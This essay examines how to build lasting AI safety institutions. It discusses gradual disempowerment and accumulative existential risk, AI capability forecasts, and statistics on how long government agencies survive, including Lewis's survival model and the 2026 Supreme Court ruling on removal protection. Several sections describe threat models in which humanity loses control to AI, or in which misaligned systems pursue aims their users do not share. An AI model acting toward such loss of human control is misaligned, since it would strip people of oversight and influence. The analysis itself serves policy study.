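# Long-term institutions for AI safety: how they are designed, what makes them last and how they fail

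## Which AI risks unfold over decades, and what could an institution do about them?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or its wider effects on society. Much of the work is technical research, but governments, companies and international organisations have also set up standing bodies to test AI systems, study their risks and, in some places, regulate them. Most of these bodies are only a few years old. Some of the harms that worry researchers could take decades to develop, so a body meant to deal with them has to outlast several governments, many budget cycles and its founders' careers.

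An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, usually with an organisation that carries them out. Its durability is how long it survives with its basic form and powers intact. Its fidelity is how closely it still pursues its founders' purpose.

An institution can last without staying true to its original purpose. English kings organised the collection of customs duties in the 13th century to fill the royal treasury. Through a chain of successor offices, those collectors became today's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It still collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Few people regret that change, but a safety body that lost its purpose in the same way would be dangerous. An inspectorate could keep its staff, budget and legal powers for fifty years, and look successful from outside, while its inspectors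 fell into the habit of approving whatever the operators sent them.

### Sudden and slow-moving risks

Slow-moving AI risks are harms from AI that accumulate over years without a single event that makes them obvious. Other AI risks involve an obvious event, such as an accident or an attack. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed, warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years.

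*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Slow-moving harms are mostly systemic risks, which cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy, meaning people's capacity to set their own goals and act on them. Early evidence on jobs suggests that officials who track only total employment could miss such harms. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Several others found that employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen since late 2022, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

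In discussing risks to human autonomy, Bengio and colleagues report a clinical study in which doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of working with it. A single study over a few months cannot settle whether the loss levels off or keeps growing, and Bengio and colleagues list the lack of long-term evidence among the main difficulties for policymakers.

### Gradual disempowerment

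Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for how slow changes could lead to catastrophe in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI, without machines suddenly seizing power.

The argument starts with why these large systems have served people tolerably well. This is partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. A company needs workers, a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make its songs and stories and pass them on. Even a ruler with no affection for the population had to keep it alive and more or less cooperative, because the ruler's strength came from its work. Nobody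 designed this implicit alignment between systems and people, and it lasts only as long as the systems need human participation to function.

AI could remove the need for human labour and thinking by taking over one task after another, wherever it is cheaper or better. This could happen without anyone intending the overall result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity as a whole, unlike a coordinated group, has no central authority, stated objectives or designed control loop. Humanity can lose control gradually through many small delegations, each rational for whoever makes it.

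People would lose their wages and, with them, their influence over economic decisions. A state that drew its revenue from AI-run production would have less reason to respond to what citizens wanted, and strikes or refusals to serve would no longer threaten it. Elections might well continue even so. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a world around 2049, after AI has matched people at most mental work, where representatives ratify algorithms' recommendations. Governments in this scenario keep rushing to deal with visible emergencies while people slowly lose influence.

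AI-driven cultural drift is the hardest of these risks to observe. Culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it, so those living through the drift might experience it as a change in what they want, not as a loss. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls this the reflexivity problem and concludes that boycotts, public consultations and elections are not enough to correct the drift, because they all rely on people noticing it.

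The failures also reinforce one another. Economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural shifts change how people spend and vote. Voters could tax AI-run firms to restore household incomes, but this would be harder if those firms funded political campaigns and AI-made media had persuaded much of the public that the firms deserved the money. AI would also pursue each system's existing goals more powerfully, widening any gap between those goals and what people want. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which they consider an existential catastrophe.

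*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing real influence over where civilisation goes and permanently lacking any realistic means to restore it. This catastrophe could happen while people remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority. The paper therefore scores how much influence people have in a given situation separately from the estimated chance of permanent loss, which could rise while people still seemed to have plenty of influence.

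### The main objection and the authors' answer

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raised the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he presents as rough notes. He grants that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that AI would remove this constraint. But he doubts that the process could disempower everyone unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued aims their users do not share.

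If wages vanished, some people would still own capital, so the income of AI-run firms would go to human shareholders, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems themselves earned. The people with money would also be the ones paying for culture. Davidson finds it hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies, with truthful AI advisers, would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. He thinks extreme concentration of power among humans is more likely. He guesses that all humans losing power despite technically well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either that concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

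"Gradual Disempowerment" answers that ownership protects people only as long as the state enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve, and in an economy without wages everyone is in the pensioner's position. People may also have little say over how income collected in their name is used, as with the king and his revenue service. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, gave the interviewer Robert Wiblin the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but an enormous new source of wealth still developed mostly without them.

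On culture, the paper replies that whoever produces most of it shapes what consumers want, so spending power alone does not give consumers control over it. The paper also predicts that AI systems inside a ministry or corporation will serve the organisation, whose interests may differ from those of the person nominally in charge. Leaders can also make short-sighted bargains. A leader might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards, and each such deal puts pressure on rivals to do the same.

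Both sides rely mostly on reasoning and analogy, and the analogy with monarchs, which both use, is weaker than it looks. English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, not through a gradual, peaceful decline. For anyone designing institutions, the dispute over who ends up with the power matters less than Davidson's claim that most of the work can wait. He argues that because the process is gradual, people will understand it better once it is under way and can respond then, with better tools. That holds only if somebody notices in time and can persuade others, and if the means of correction still work.

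### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A decisive AI risk would lead to this through an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but are significant in total.

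She borrows the mechanism from systems analysis. A disturbance spreads through connected systems and grows as its effects feed back on one another, until at some threshold the whole changes state abruptly. Her example is a thought experiment about a "perfect storm" in 2040, with an illustrative date and figures. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking power grids, and surveillance has spread through both democracies and autocracies.

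The path Kasirzadeh describes ends in collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without a crisis, and society might run smoothly throughout. An institution monitoring these risks should therefore look for different signs of each. Fragility ought to show in outages, near misses and slow recoveries, but people's loss of influence might show only in who makes the decisions and whether anyone can still reverse them.

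In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) identifies a weakness in both accounts: their feedback loops only make matters worse, and hardly anyone organises against the slide towards disaster. He expects conflict and mobilisation, sometimes set off by the mere anticipation of advanced AI, and therefore futures that branch, reverse or jump. History supports him. But people respond to a situation as they understand it, so they will resist a slow harm only if somebody has made it visible. If *Memetic Capture* is right about culture, whoever does this will have to measure the harm from outside, and will first have to decide which changes in taste and belief count as losses, a judgement that no instrument can make for them.

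### The jobs an institution can do

An institution can measure such risks, warn of them, set rules, investigate harm and preserve what has been learned. Researchers, journalists and courts already do some of this, but they cannot easily provide continuity. Without it, each of these five jobs fails in a different way.

A slow-moving risk is visible only as a trend, and someone has to take the same measurement in the same way for years to see it. Researchers can't say that doctors' unaided detection has fallen, for example, unless someone measured it before the AI arrived. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in how people actually use language models and connects them to the larger process. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the teams' output departs from human values, important work will depart from those values too. A single study like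 this can't show a trend. Someone would have to repeat it on comparable data, and Bengio and colleagues describe access to data on how people use AI as limited.

Warnings about AI risks can come early. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the phenomenon. Such a signal is useful if some office has the duty to look for it and enough standing to be heard. Officials who receive a warning face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A long public record of past warnings, right and wrong, helps them judge the next one, and a body founded last year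 does not have one. Kasirzadeh notes that the threshold for raising the alarm also needs regular revision as technology and society change. Whoever revises it should know why the old one was chosen.

Rules affect slow risks largely by shaping what organizations expect. A firm choosing between training junior staff and replacing them looks years ahead, as does a hospital deciding how much unaided practice its doctors should keep up. Neither will give much weight to a rule that may be repealed after the next election. But a rule that can never change is no better while the evidence is still coming in. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers want responses to AI's effects on jobs to be adaptable while giving businesses and workers enough certainty to invest and train.

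Slow harms are harder to investigate than accidents such as plane crashes, because they leave no wreck and have no single date. Investigators must work back through years of decisions, which is possible only if someone kept the records and the law still entitles investigators to see them. They will also have to examine organisations as well as AI systems, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* traces most safety failures partly to the way organisations manage risk.

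An institution's memory supports all its other work. Officials retire, companies replace their models, and once nobody remembers the reasons for a rule, it is easy to repeal it or to follow it without serving its purpose. An institution preserves its memory by keeping old data readable, recording why it chose a threshold and what went wrong with the previous one, and training successors before its founders leave. It also has to keep measuring the same thing, because an unannounced change in what it measures breaks the data series just as closing would.

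In most countries that have anything close to such a body, it is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks but usually has no power to regulate. A regulator can order a company to hand over information or withdraw a product, and can punish it for refusing, whereas an institute generally depends on the access companies agree to give and on how persuasive its findings are. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also provides part of the secretariat for the report by Bengio and colleagues, can measure risks and warn about them, but other bodies have to make any binding rules.

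## If AI changes within months, why build institutions for decades?

Researchers disagree about whether long-lived institutions are worth building, partly because they disagree about how fast AI is improving and partly because they disagree about how long the risk period will last, meaning the years in which human institutions can still affect how AI turns out. An office that takes the same measurement for thirty years suits a risk that grows over that time. It looks less useful if AI transforms the world in five years, or if the AI systems of 2040 can design better institutions than people can found today.

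### Casper's case and the replies

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues for lasting institutions in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (March 2025). He objects to his field's habit of asking for people's "timelines", as though humanity's future will be secured or lost at a single moment. If AI becomes highly transformative and people survive, he reasons, either one coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. He expects it to spread, as earlier powerful technologies did, and thinks some of the leading developers will then almost inevitably be malicious or reckless, however careful the others are.

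Much technical safety research is about alignment, which means making AI systems pursue their operators' aims. Casper argues that alignment could make the world safe only if the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if no catastrophe came from society-wide effects such as gradual disempowerment. He compares AI with nuclear technology. Engineers have almost solved the technical problem there, since reactors and bombs reliably do what their owners want, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. Casper expects AI safety to be a similar "neverending, unsexy struggle" and wants the field to concentrate on government capacity, transparency, accountability and disaster preparation.

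The nuclear comparison is good evidence that institutions are still needed once a technology is under technical control. But a bomb has no aims of its own, so the comparison gives little reason to think the technical problem of AI is nearly solved. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, similarly objected that without a solution to alignment, more and more people would learn to build powerful systems that do not care whether humans live or die, and that running those systems would be very profitable. Inventing better precautions for studying dangerous viruses was not a waste of time, even though some laboratories still use inadequate ones.

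Casper answered that he is glad such solutions exist, but that the leading companies give alignment more attention than its usefulness warrants. He thinks progress on it also speeds up AI development and makes misuse more dangerous. He added that existing alignment techniques are more likely than not good enough. This is his most doubtful claim, but the argument for lasting institutions doesn't depend on it. If alignment stays hard, somebody will have to check each new generation of systems, and that work has no obvious end either.

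Another commenter objected to the word "neverending". The commenter expected a pivotal period of "at most a few decades", in which humanity hands over control to a more intelligent successor, such as AI systems or people with enhanced minds. The commenter argued that greater intelligence can solve most coordination problems, so today's institutional difficulties will become obsolete. Casper suspected that the argument depended on ordinary institutions losing control to a small regime. The commenter denied this and compared the change to the way democracy and the internet had already transformed governments. The commenter cared whether institutions govern well and saw no value in preserving the present ones for their own sake.

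Even if the commenter is right about the timing, a few decades is a long time for a public body. It would have to survive perhaps half a dozen elections, and most AI safety bodies have yet to survive two. The claim about intelligence is harder to assess. Smarter systems could help where governments fail out of ignorance, for example because they do not know how to verify a treaty. They would help less where interests conflict, since each side would have better advice on how to get its own way. Before the handover, people would also need a competent way to judge whether the new institutions were an improvement.

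### How fast AI is changing

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

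METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would increase eightfold in a year and about four-thousandfold over a four-year term of government. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

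The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons changes little when other people reanalyse the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 minutes to 30 was also much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

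METR's test also became outdated quickly. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and by May 2026 it was warning that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. It has since added longer tasks. An institution that wants comparable data over decades will face the same problem many times, and will have to run each new test alongside the old one for a while to connect the two series.

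A long horizon does not mean that AI can take over most work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. Newsroom America reports that in one of METR's newer tests, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capability, which may not be the ideal measure, but the choice of index alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

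Forecasts of when AI will reach major milestones differ by decades. At the short end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Previously, the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

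The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a more demanding milestone. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system's work would have to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

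Panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% in both groups. Panelists then gave a year, assuming this would happen. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Combined with the 80% estimate, the experts' median year implies a chance of only about 40% by 2050.

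The panel's forecasts may be too low. At the start of the survey, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and both groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were about 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

All of these forecasts are about when powerful AI will arrive, not when its risks will end. If the experts' median is right, a body founded in 2027 will be 23 years old when AGI appears, and its hardest work may only be starting. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AGI will appear while the body is still hiring staff.

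### Preparing without betting on a date

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. It assumes there is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. It also assumes that nobody knows what this AI will be able to do or how best to govern it, and that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight.

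Finally, they assume that competence takes years to build. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and draft powers that are lawful and flexible. If it waits to start until the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response.

Most of their proposals would give governments better information. Companies would have to report on their most advanced models, employees could warn officials of dangers without losing their jobs, and public bodies would test models themselves. Winter and Bullock also want to leave definitions to agencies that can update them. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training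 run of the base model for a leading system. The legislature would have had to pass a new bill to change the threshold.

Critics could object that officials will look for reasons to use new powers, or that a government could turn those powers against its opponents. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the second danger. They argue that testing models and gathering information are much harder to abuse, as long as elected politicians supervise the agencies.

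Their argument about resources is weaker. They would have governments commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital because even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify it. The same reasoning would support almost any proposal with a small chance of helping, and legislators' time and qualified recruits are scarce. A modest budget is easier to defend. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney estimates that a fully capable Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would cost about $84 million a year.

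Winter and Bullock argue for starting early, which doesn't by itself justify building institutions to last decades. They accept that most of their measures would be redundant if progress stalled and transformative AI was no longer expected. Still, a government that closes a competent body loses the years it took to build, and a later government may not have time to rebuild it. That is a reason to make staff, records and access to companies durable. Rules should be easier to change, because a bad one that stays in force removes options.

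Watney, who leads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, also wants institutions that would be useful across many possible timelines and could survive changes of government. He points out that people had about a quarter of a century to build the institutions of the nuclear era, and that it took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric testing. He expects there to be much less time for AI. Among other things, he suggests building technical bodies outside government, where they can grow faster, and attaching them to the state later if necessary.

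### An illustration: how long would the body have to last?

A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates, can show how much a safety body's value depends on its survival. Suppose a body founded today needs five years to become competent, then provides one unit of value in each remaining year of the risk period. If that period lasts under 5 years, the body is never ready in time. If it lasts 5 to 20 years, with 12 as typical, the body has 7 useful years. If it lasts over 20 years, with 40 as typical, the body has 35 useful years, 15 of them in its first two decades and 20 afterwards.

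If the three cases have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the expected number of useful years is 0.4 × 7 + 0.3 × 35, or 13.3. Six of these years (0.3 × 20) come after year 20. The table repeats the calculation with other probabilities.

| Chance that the risk period lasts under 5 / 5 to 20 / over 20 years | Expected useful years | Of which in years 5 to 20 | Of which after year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
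| 10% / 30% / 60% | 23.1 | 11.1 (48%) | 12.0 (52%) |
| 30% / 40% / 30% | 13.3 | 7.3 (55%) | 6.0 (45%) |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 5.6 | 3.6 (64%) | 2.0 (36%) |
| 90% / 8% / 2% | 1.3 | 0.9 (68%) | 0.4 (32%) |

The body's total value falls steeply as a short risk period becomes more likely, but the share that depends on surviving past year 20 falls only from about half to about a third. This is because the body achieves nothing in the short case however durable it is, so durability matters only in the longer cases. People who expect a short risk period have good reason to spend less on the body, but much less reason to design it to close after a decade. With the probabilities in the second row, a body that closed after ten years would provide only 26% of the possible value.

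These shares give every year equal weight. If the decisive choices come early, as the second commenter's view suggests, later years should count for less. If each year after the twentieth counts a quarter as much as an earlier one, the later years' share in the second row falls from 45% to 17%. The calculation also assumes that the body keeps doing its job, and a body that survives without doing its job adds nothing.

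The time it takes to become competent matters most to those who expect a short risk period. If the body needed only two years to become competent, and a short period typically lasted three years, the expected value would rise by about 12% in the first row and nearly double in the last.

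## How long do government agencies last, and what protects them?

Government agencies have a reputation for lasting forever. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by checking which of the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 were still there in 1973. Only about 15% had disappeared.

That figure overstates how durable agencies are. Lewis (2004) points out in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that Kaufman's sample favours survivors. Every agency on the 1923 list had already got through its early years, and any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973 is missing from the data.

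Lewis followed agencies from their creation instead. He used the US government's official manual to list 423 agencies that began work between 1946 and 1997, leaving out purely advisory bodies. By the end of 1997, 250 (59%) had ended. The median agency had lasted ten years, counting only the years up to 1997 for those still open.

A yearly rate avoids this problem. Lewis's statistical analysis covers 6,376 agency-years, so 250 endings amount to about 4% a year. If that risk stayed constant, half of all new agencies would end within about 18 years. Kaufman's 15% over fifty years is only about 0.3% a year.

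*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) counts changes in an agency's structure, not its function. It includes agencies that lost their separate identity while their work continued elsewhere, which is the usual outcome according to Lewis, but excludes those that were only renamed or moved whole to another department. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, a transport regulator, in 1995, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining work. Sometimes a termination reflects a stronger commitment to the same work, as when the government closed four narcotics agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration. But when Republicans abolished the Bureau of Mines after winning Congress in 1994, most of its functions ended too.

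The 4% therefore measures agencies' durability, but it doesn't show whether the government kept doing their work. Even a reshuffle can harm a body that tracks slow-moving risks, because it may break the data series.

### Why politicians tie their own hands

Some agencies have insulation, meaning legal features such as fixed terms or separate funding that shield them from the government of the day. The usual explanation for why politicians give up this control is that they need to make a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because breaking it later would be hard or damaging.

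Political scientists explain this insulation in two ways. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argue that it makes a bargain possible. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president all prefer a new policy to the present one, but each fears that the others will bend it afterwards. The president directs most agencies and so has the best opportunity to do this, and the others have little reason to believe a promise not to. A detailed statute and strict procedures make the promise believable by taking away the opportunity, so the three can agree.

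According to Terry Moe, a coalition in power knows that its opponents will eventually win an election. The interest groups behind it know this too, and they reward legislators less for a policy that they expect to disappear in four years. The coalition therefore makes the policy hard for its opponents to change, even though this means giving up some of its own control.

Both versions could apply to AI. A company might share confidential test results with a government body only if it trusted the next government not to misuse them. A legislature that had just passed a safety law might want to protect that law from a later legislature with closer ties to the industry.

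Lewis notices a gap in both versions. The election that brings an agency's opponents to power also lets them repeal the law that protects it, so insulation works only if repeal is difficult.

Agencies in the United States last partly because repeal is hard. It takes a new law, which must pass both chambers, often by more than a bare majority, and usually needs the president's support. A party rarely gains that much control by winning one election. But closures rise after a change of party, so the difficulty of legislating doesn't fully explain why agencies last.

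Lewis's explanation is that Congress often does not want to close an insulated agency. Views differ widely from one president to the next, while those of the median member of Congress change slowly. An agency insulated from the president but not from Congress will tend to do what Congress wants. One insulated from both will stay close to the views of the Congress that founded it, which the present Congress can probably accept.

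Survival statistics don't distinguish an agency that lasts by following each new Congress from one that lasts while keeping to its founders' purpose. Lewis could not check how often either happens, because nobody has a measure of policy that works across hundreds of agencies. He assumed that insulated agencies stay closer to Congress and tested only whether they live longer.

### What goes with a longer life

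Insulated agencies do last longer. Lewis estimated survival chances for agencies with and without each kind of insulation, holding their other characteristics at average values. Agencies that Congress created by statute were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to survive fifty years than agencies created by executive action, which a president can often close with a signature.

Freedom from White House budget review made a larger difference. Most agencies must send their spending requests to the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president and can cut the requests before Congress sees them. Agencies that escaped this review had close to a 60% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 20% for the rest. Rules that limit how many members of a commission may come from one party more than doubled the chance of lasting that long. Fixed terms for an agency's leaders had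 the weakest of these effects, raising the chance from about 25% to 35%.

Lewis also looked at agencies that Congress had excluded from the president's former power to reorganise the government. They seemed the safest, but he warns against relying on the estimate because only one of them ended during the period.

Regulators also lasted longer, with a 48% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 25% for other agencies. Commissions were less likely to survive than agencies with a single head, once Lewis had allowed for the fixed terms and party rules that commissions often have. He suggests that their reputation for slowness made them easier targets for termination.

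An agency's yearly risk of termination was 65% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk also rose when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, because an agency's supporters then had no branch of government from which to defend it. According to Lewis's earlier analysis, the risk was roughly two and a half times as high in wartime as in peacetime, because presidents reorganized the government to fight.

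The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, whose job was to measure and forecast, angered members of Congress by predicting cotton prices they did not like. Southern conservatives also objected to the treatment of race in its survey of a Mississippi community. When the Eisenhower administration took office, the new agriculture secretary closed the bureau and divided its work between two other services. An office that reports on AI's effects on jobs or children could make enemies in a similar way.

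### A worked example

Lewis's published estimates make it possible to calculate the survival chances of a particular design. His model gives the probability S(t) that an agency survives at least t years:

S(t) = 1 − Φ[(ln t − μ) / σ]

Here t is the number of years and ln is the natural logarithm. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of cases below a point on a bell curve, based on that point's distance from the middle. The number σ, 1.39 in Lewis's data, measures how widely lifetimes vary. The number μ, the logarithm of the median lifetime, depends on the agency's design.

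An ordinary agency created by executive order has a μ of 2.26, which means a median life of about 9.6 years. A statute adds 0.49 to μ, being a regulator adds 0.94, fixed terms add 0.43, party balance adds 1.16, and being a commission subtracts 0.69. Because μ is the natural logarithm of the median lifetime in years, adding to it multiplies that lifetime. A statute multiplies it by about 1.6 and party balance by about 3.2, while a commission structure halves it.

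For an agency with a statute and none of the other features, μ is 2.26 + 0.49, or 2.75. The logarithm of 50 is 3.91, so the expression in brackets is (3.91 − 2.75) / 1.39, or about 0.84. Φ(0.84) is 0.80, so 80% of such agencies would end within fifty years and 20% would survive. The table gives the same calculation for other designs.

| Design | μ | Median life (years) | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years |
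|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created by executive order | 2.26 | 10 | 49% | 30% | 12% |
| Created by statute | 2.75 | 16 | 63% | 43% | 20% |
| Statutory regulator with a single head | 3.69 | 40 | 84% | 69% | 44% |
| Statutory regulator run by a commission | 3.00 | 20 | 69% | 50% | 26% |
| The same commission with fixed terms and party balance | 4.59 | 98 | 95% | 87% | 69% |

These figures are calculated from Lewis's table of coefficients, and he does not report them himself. They differ from his own percentages because they set all his other variables to zero, whereas he holds them at their averages.

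The estimates in the bottom row are the least certain. Only 23 agencies in the data had party-balance rules, and moving the coefficient for those rules up or down by one standard error changes the fifty-year survival estimate from 69% to as low as 54% or as high as 81%. The median life of 98 years is an extrapolation, because Lewis observed no agency for longer than 52 years. The top rows are based on many more cases. They suggest that a safety body without a statute has about an even chance of lasting ten years.

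The table also can't show how much longer a given agency would last if Congress amended its law to insulate it. Legislators take the most care to insulate agencies that they and their supporters value, and such agencies would probably last longer anyway. Insulation is therefore partly a product of the same politics that determine how long an agency lasts, a problem statisticians call endogeneity. The table could overstate the effect of insulation, but it could also understate it, because Congress has most reason to insulate an agency when it expects hostile presidents.

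Lewis tried to address this by controlling for the year each agency was created and the politics at the time, including whether different parties held Congress and the White House, how far apart their views were and how secure the majority was. His conclusions held each time. He could not measure how strongly an agency's beneficiaries supported it, so he had to use its type of work as a rough substitute. This is a serious omission, because a well-organised group of supporters could both win insulation for an agency and save it from closure.

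### Britain, where repeal is easier

In Britain, a government with a parliamentary majority can usually pass the laws it wants, so a statute should protect an agency less than it does in the United States. In *The Politics of Agency Death* (2016), Oliver James and colleagues studied the survival of British executive agencies, which carry out government services at some distance from ministers. They found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and that agencies missing their performance targets were no more likely to close than those meeting them.

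This finding suggests that good work may not protect an agency, though founders often hope it will. It fits the American evidence on party turnover, although in Britain the threat can come from a colleague in the same party who wants to make a mark.

*Credibility and Agency Termination under Parliamentarism* (Thomas Greasley and Chris Hanretty, 2016) examined a wider group of 723 British public bodies and found that those that helped to make government promises credible tended to last longer. If so, commitments have some force even where a majority could easily break them. A government that closes such a body loses trust, so a minister may hesitate to do it.

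### The Supreme Court's rulings of June 2026

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended removal protection, one of the main forms of insulation, for most American regulators. Removal protection is a rule that an agency's head can be dismissed only for stated causes such as neglect of duty.

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress gave its five commissioners staggered seven-year terms, allowed no more than three of them to belong to one party, and let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of these grounds and told them that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 ruling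 that upheld the commissioners' protection from dismissal.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises it does so on the president's behalf, and the president must be able to remove them at will. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, all of which the majority considered executive powers.

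Roberts also argued that voters know whom to hold accountable when one elected person answers for the whole executive branch, and that Congress makes responsibility more diffuse when it divides power among officials whom nobody can dismiss. Roberts added that agencies independent of the president are still subject to politics, because they often become more subservient to Congress.

Lewis's account supports Roberts on this last point, because it holds that insulated agencies survive largely because they suit Congress. Lewis also shares the worry about fragmented government, and gives Harry Truman as an example. As a senator in the 1930s, Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways so that transport would be "no political football", but as president he complained that transport policy had become incoherent and wanted a single department.

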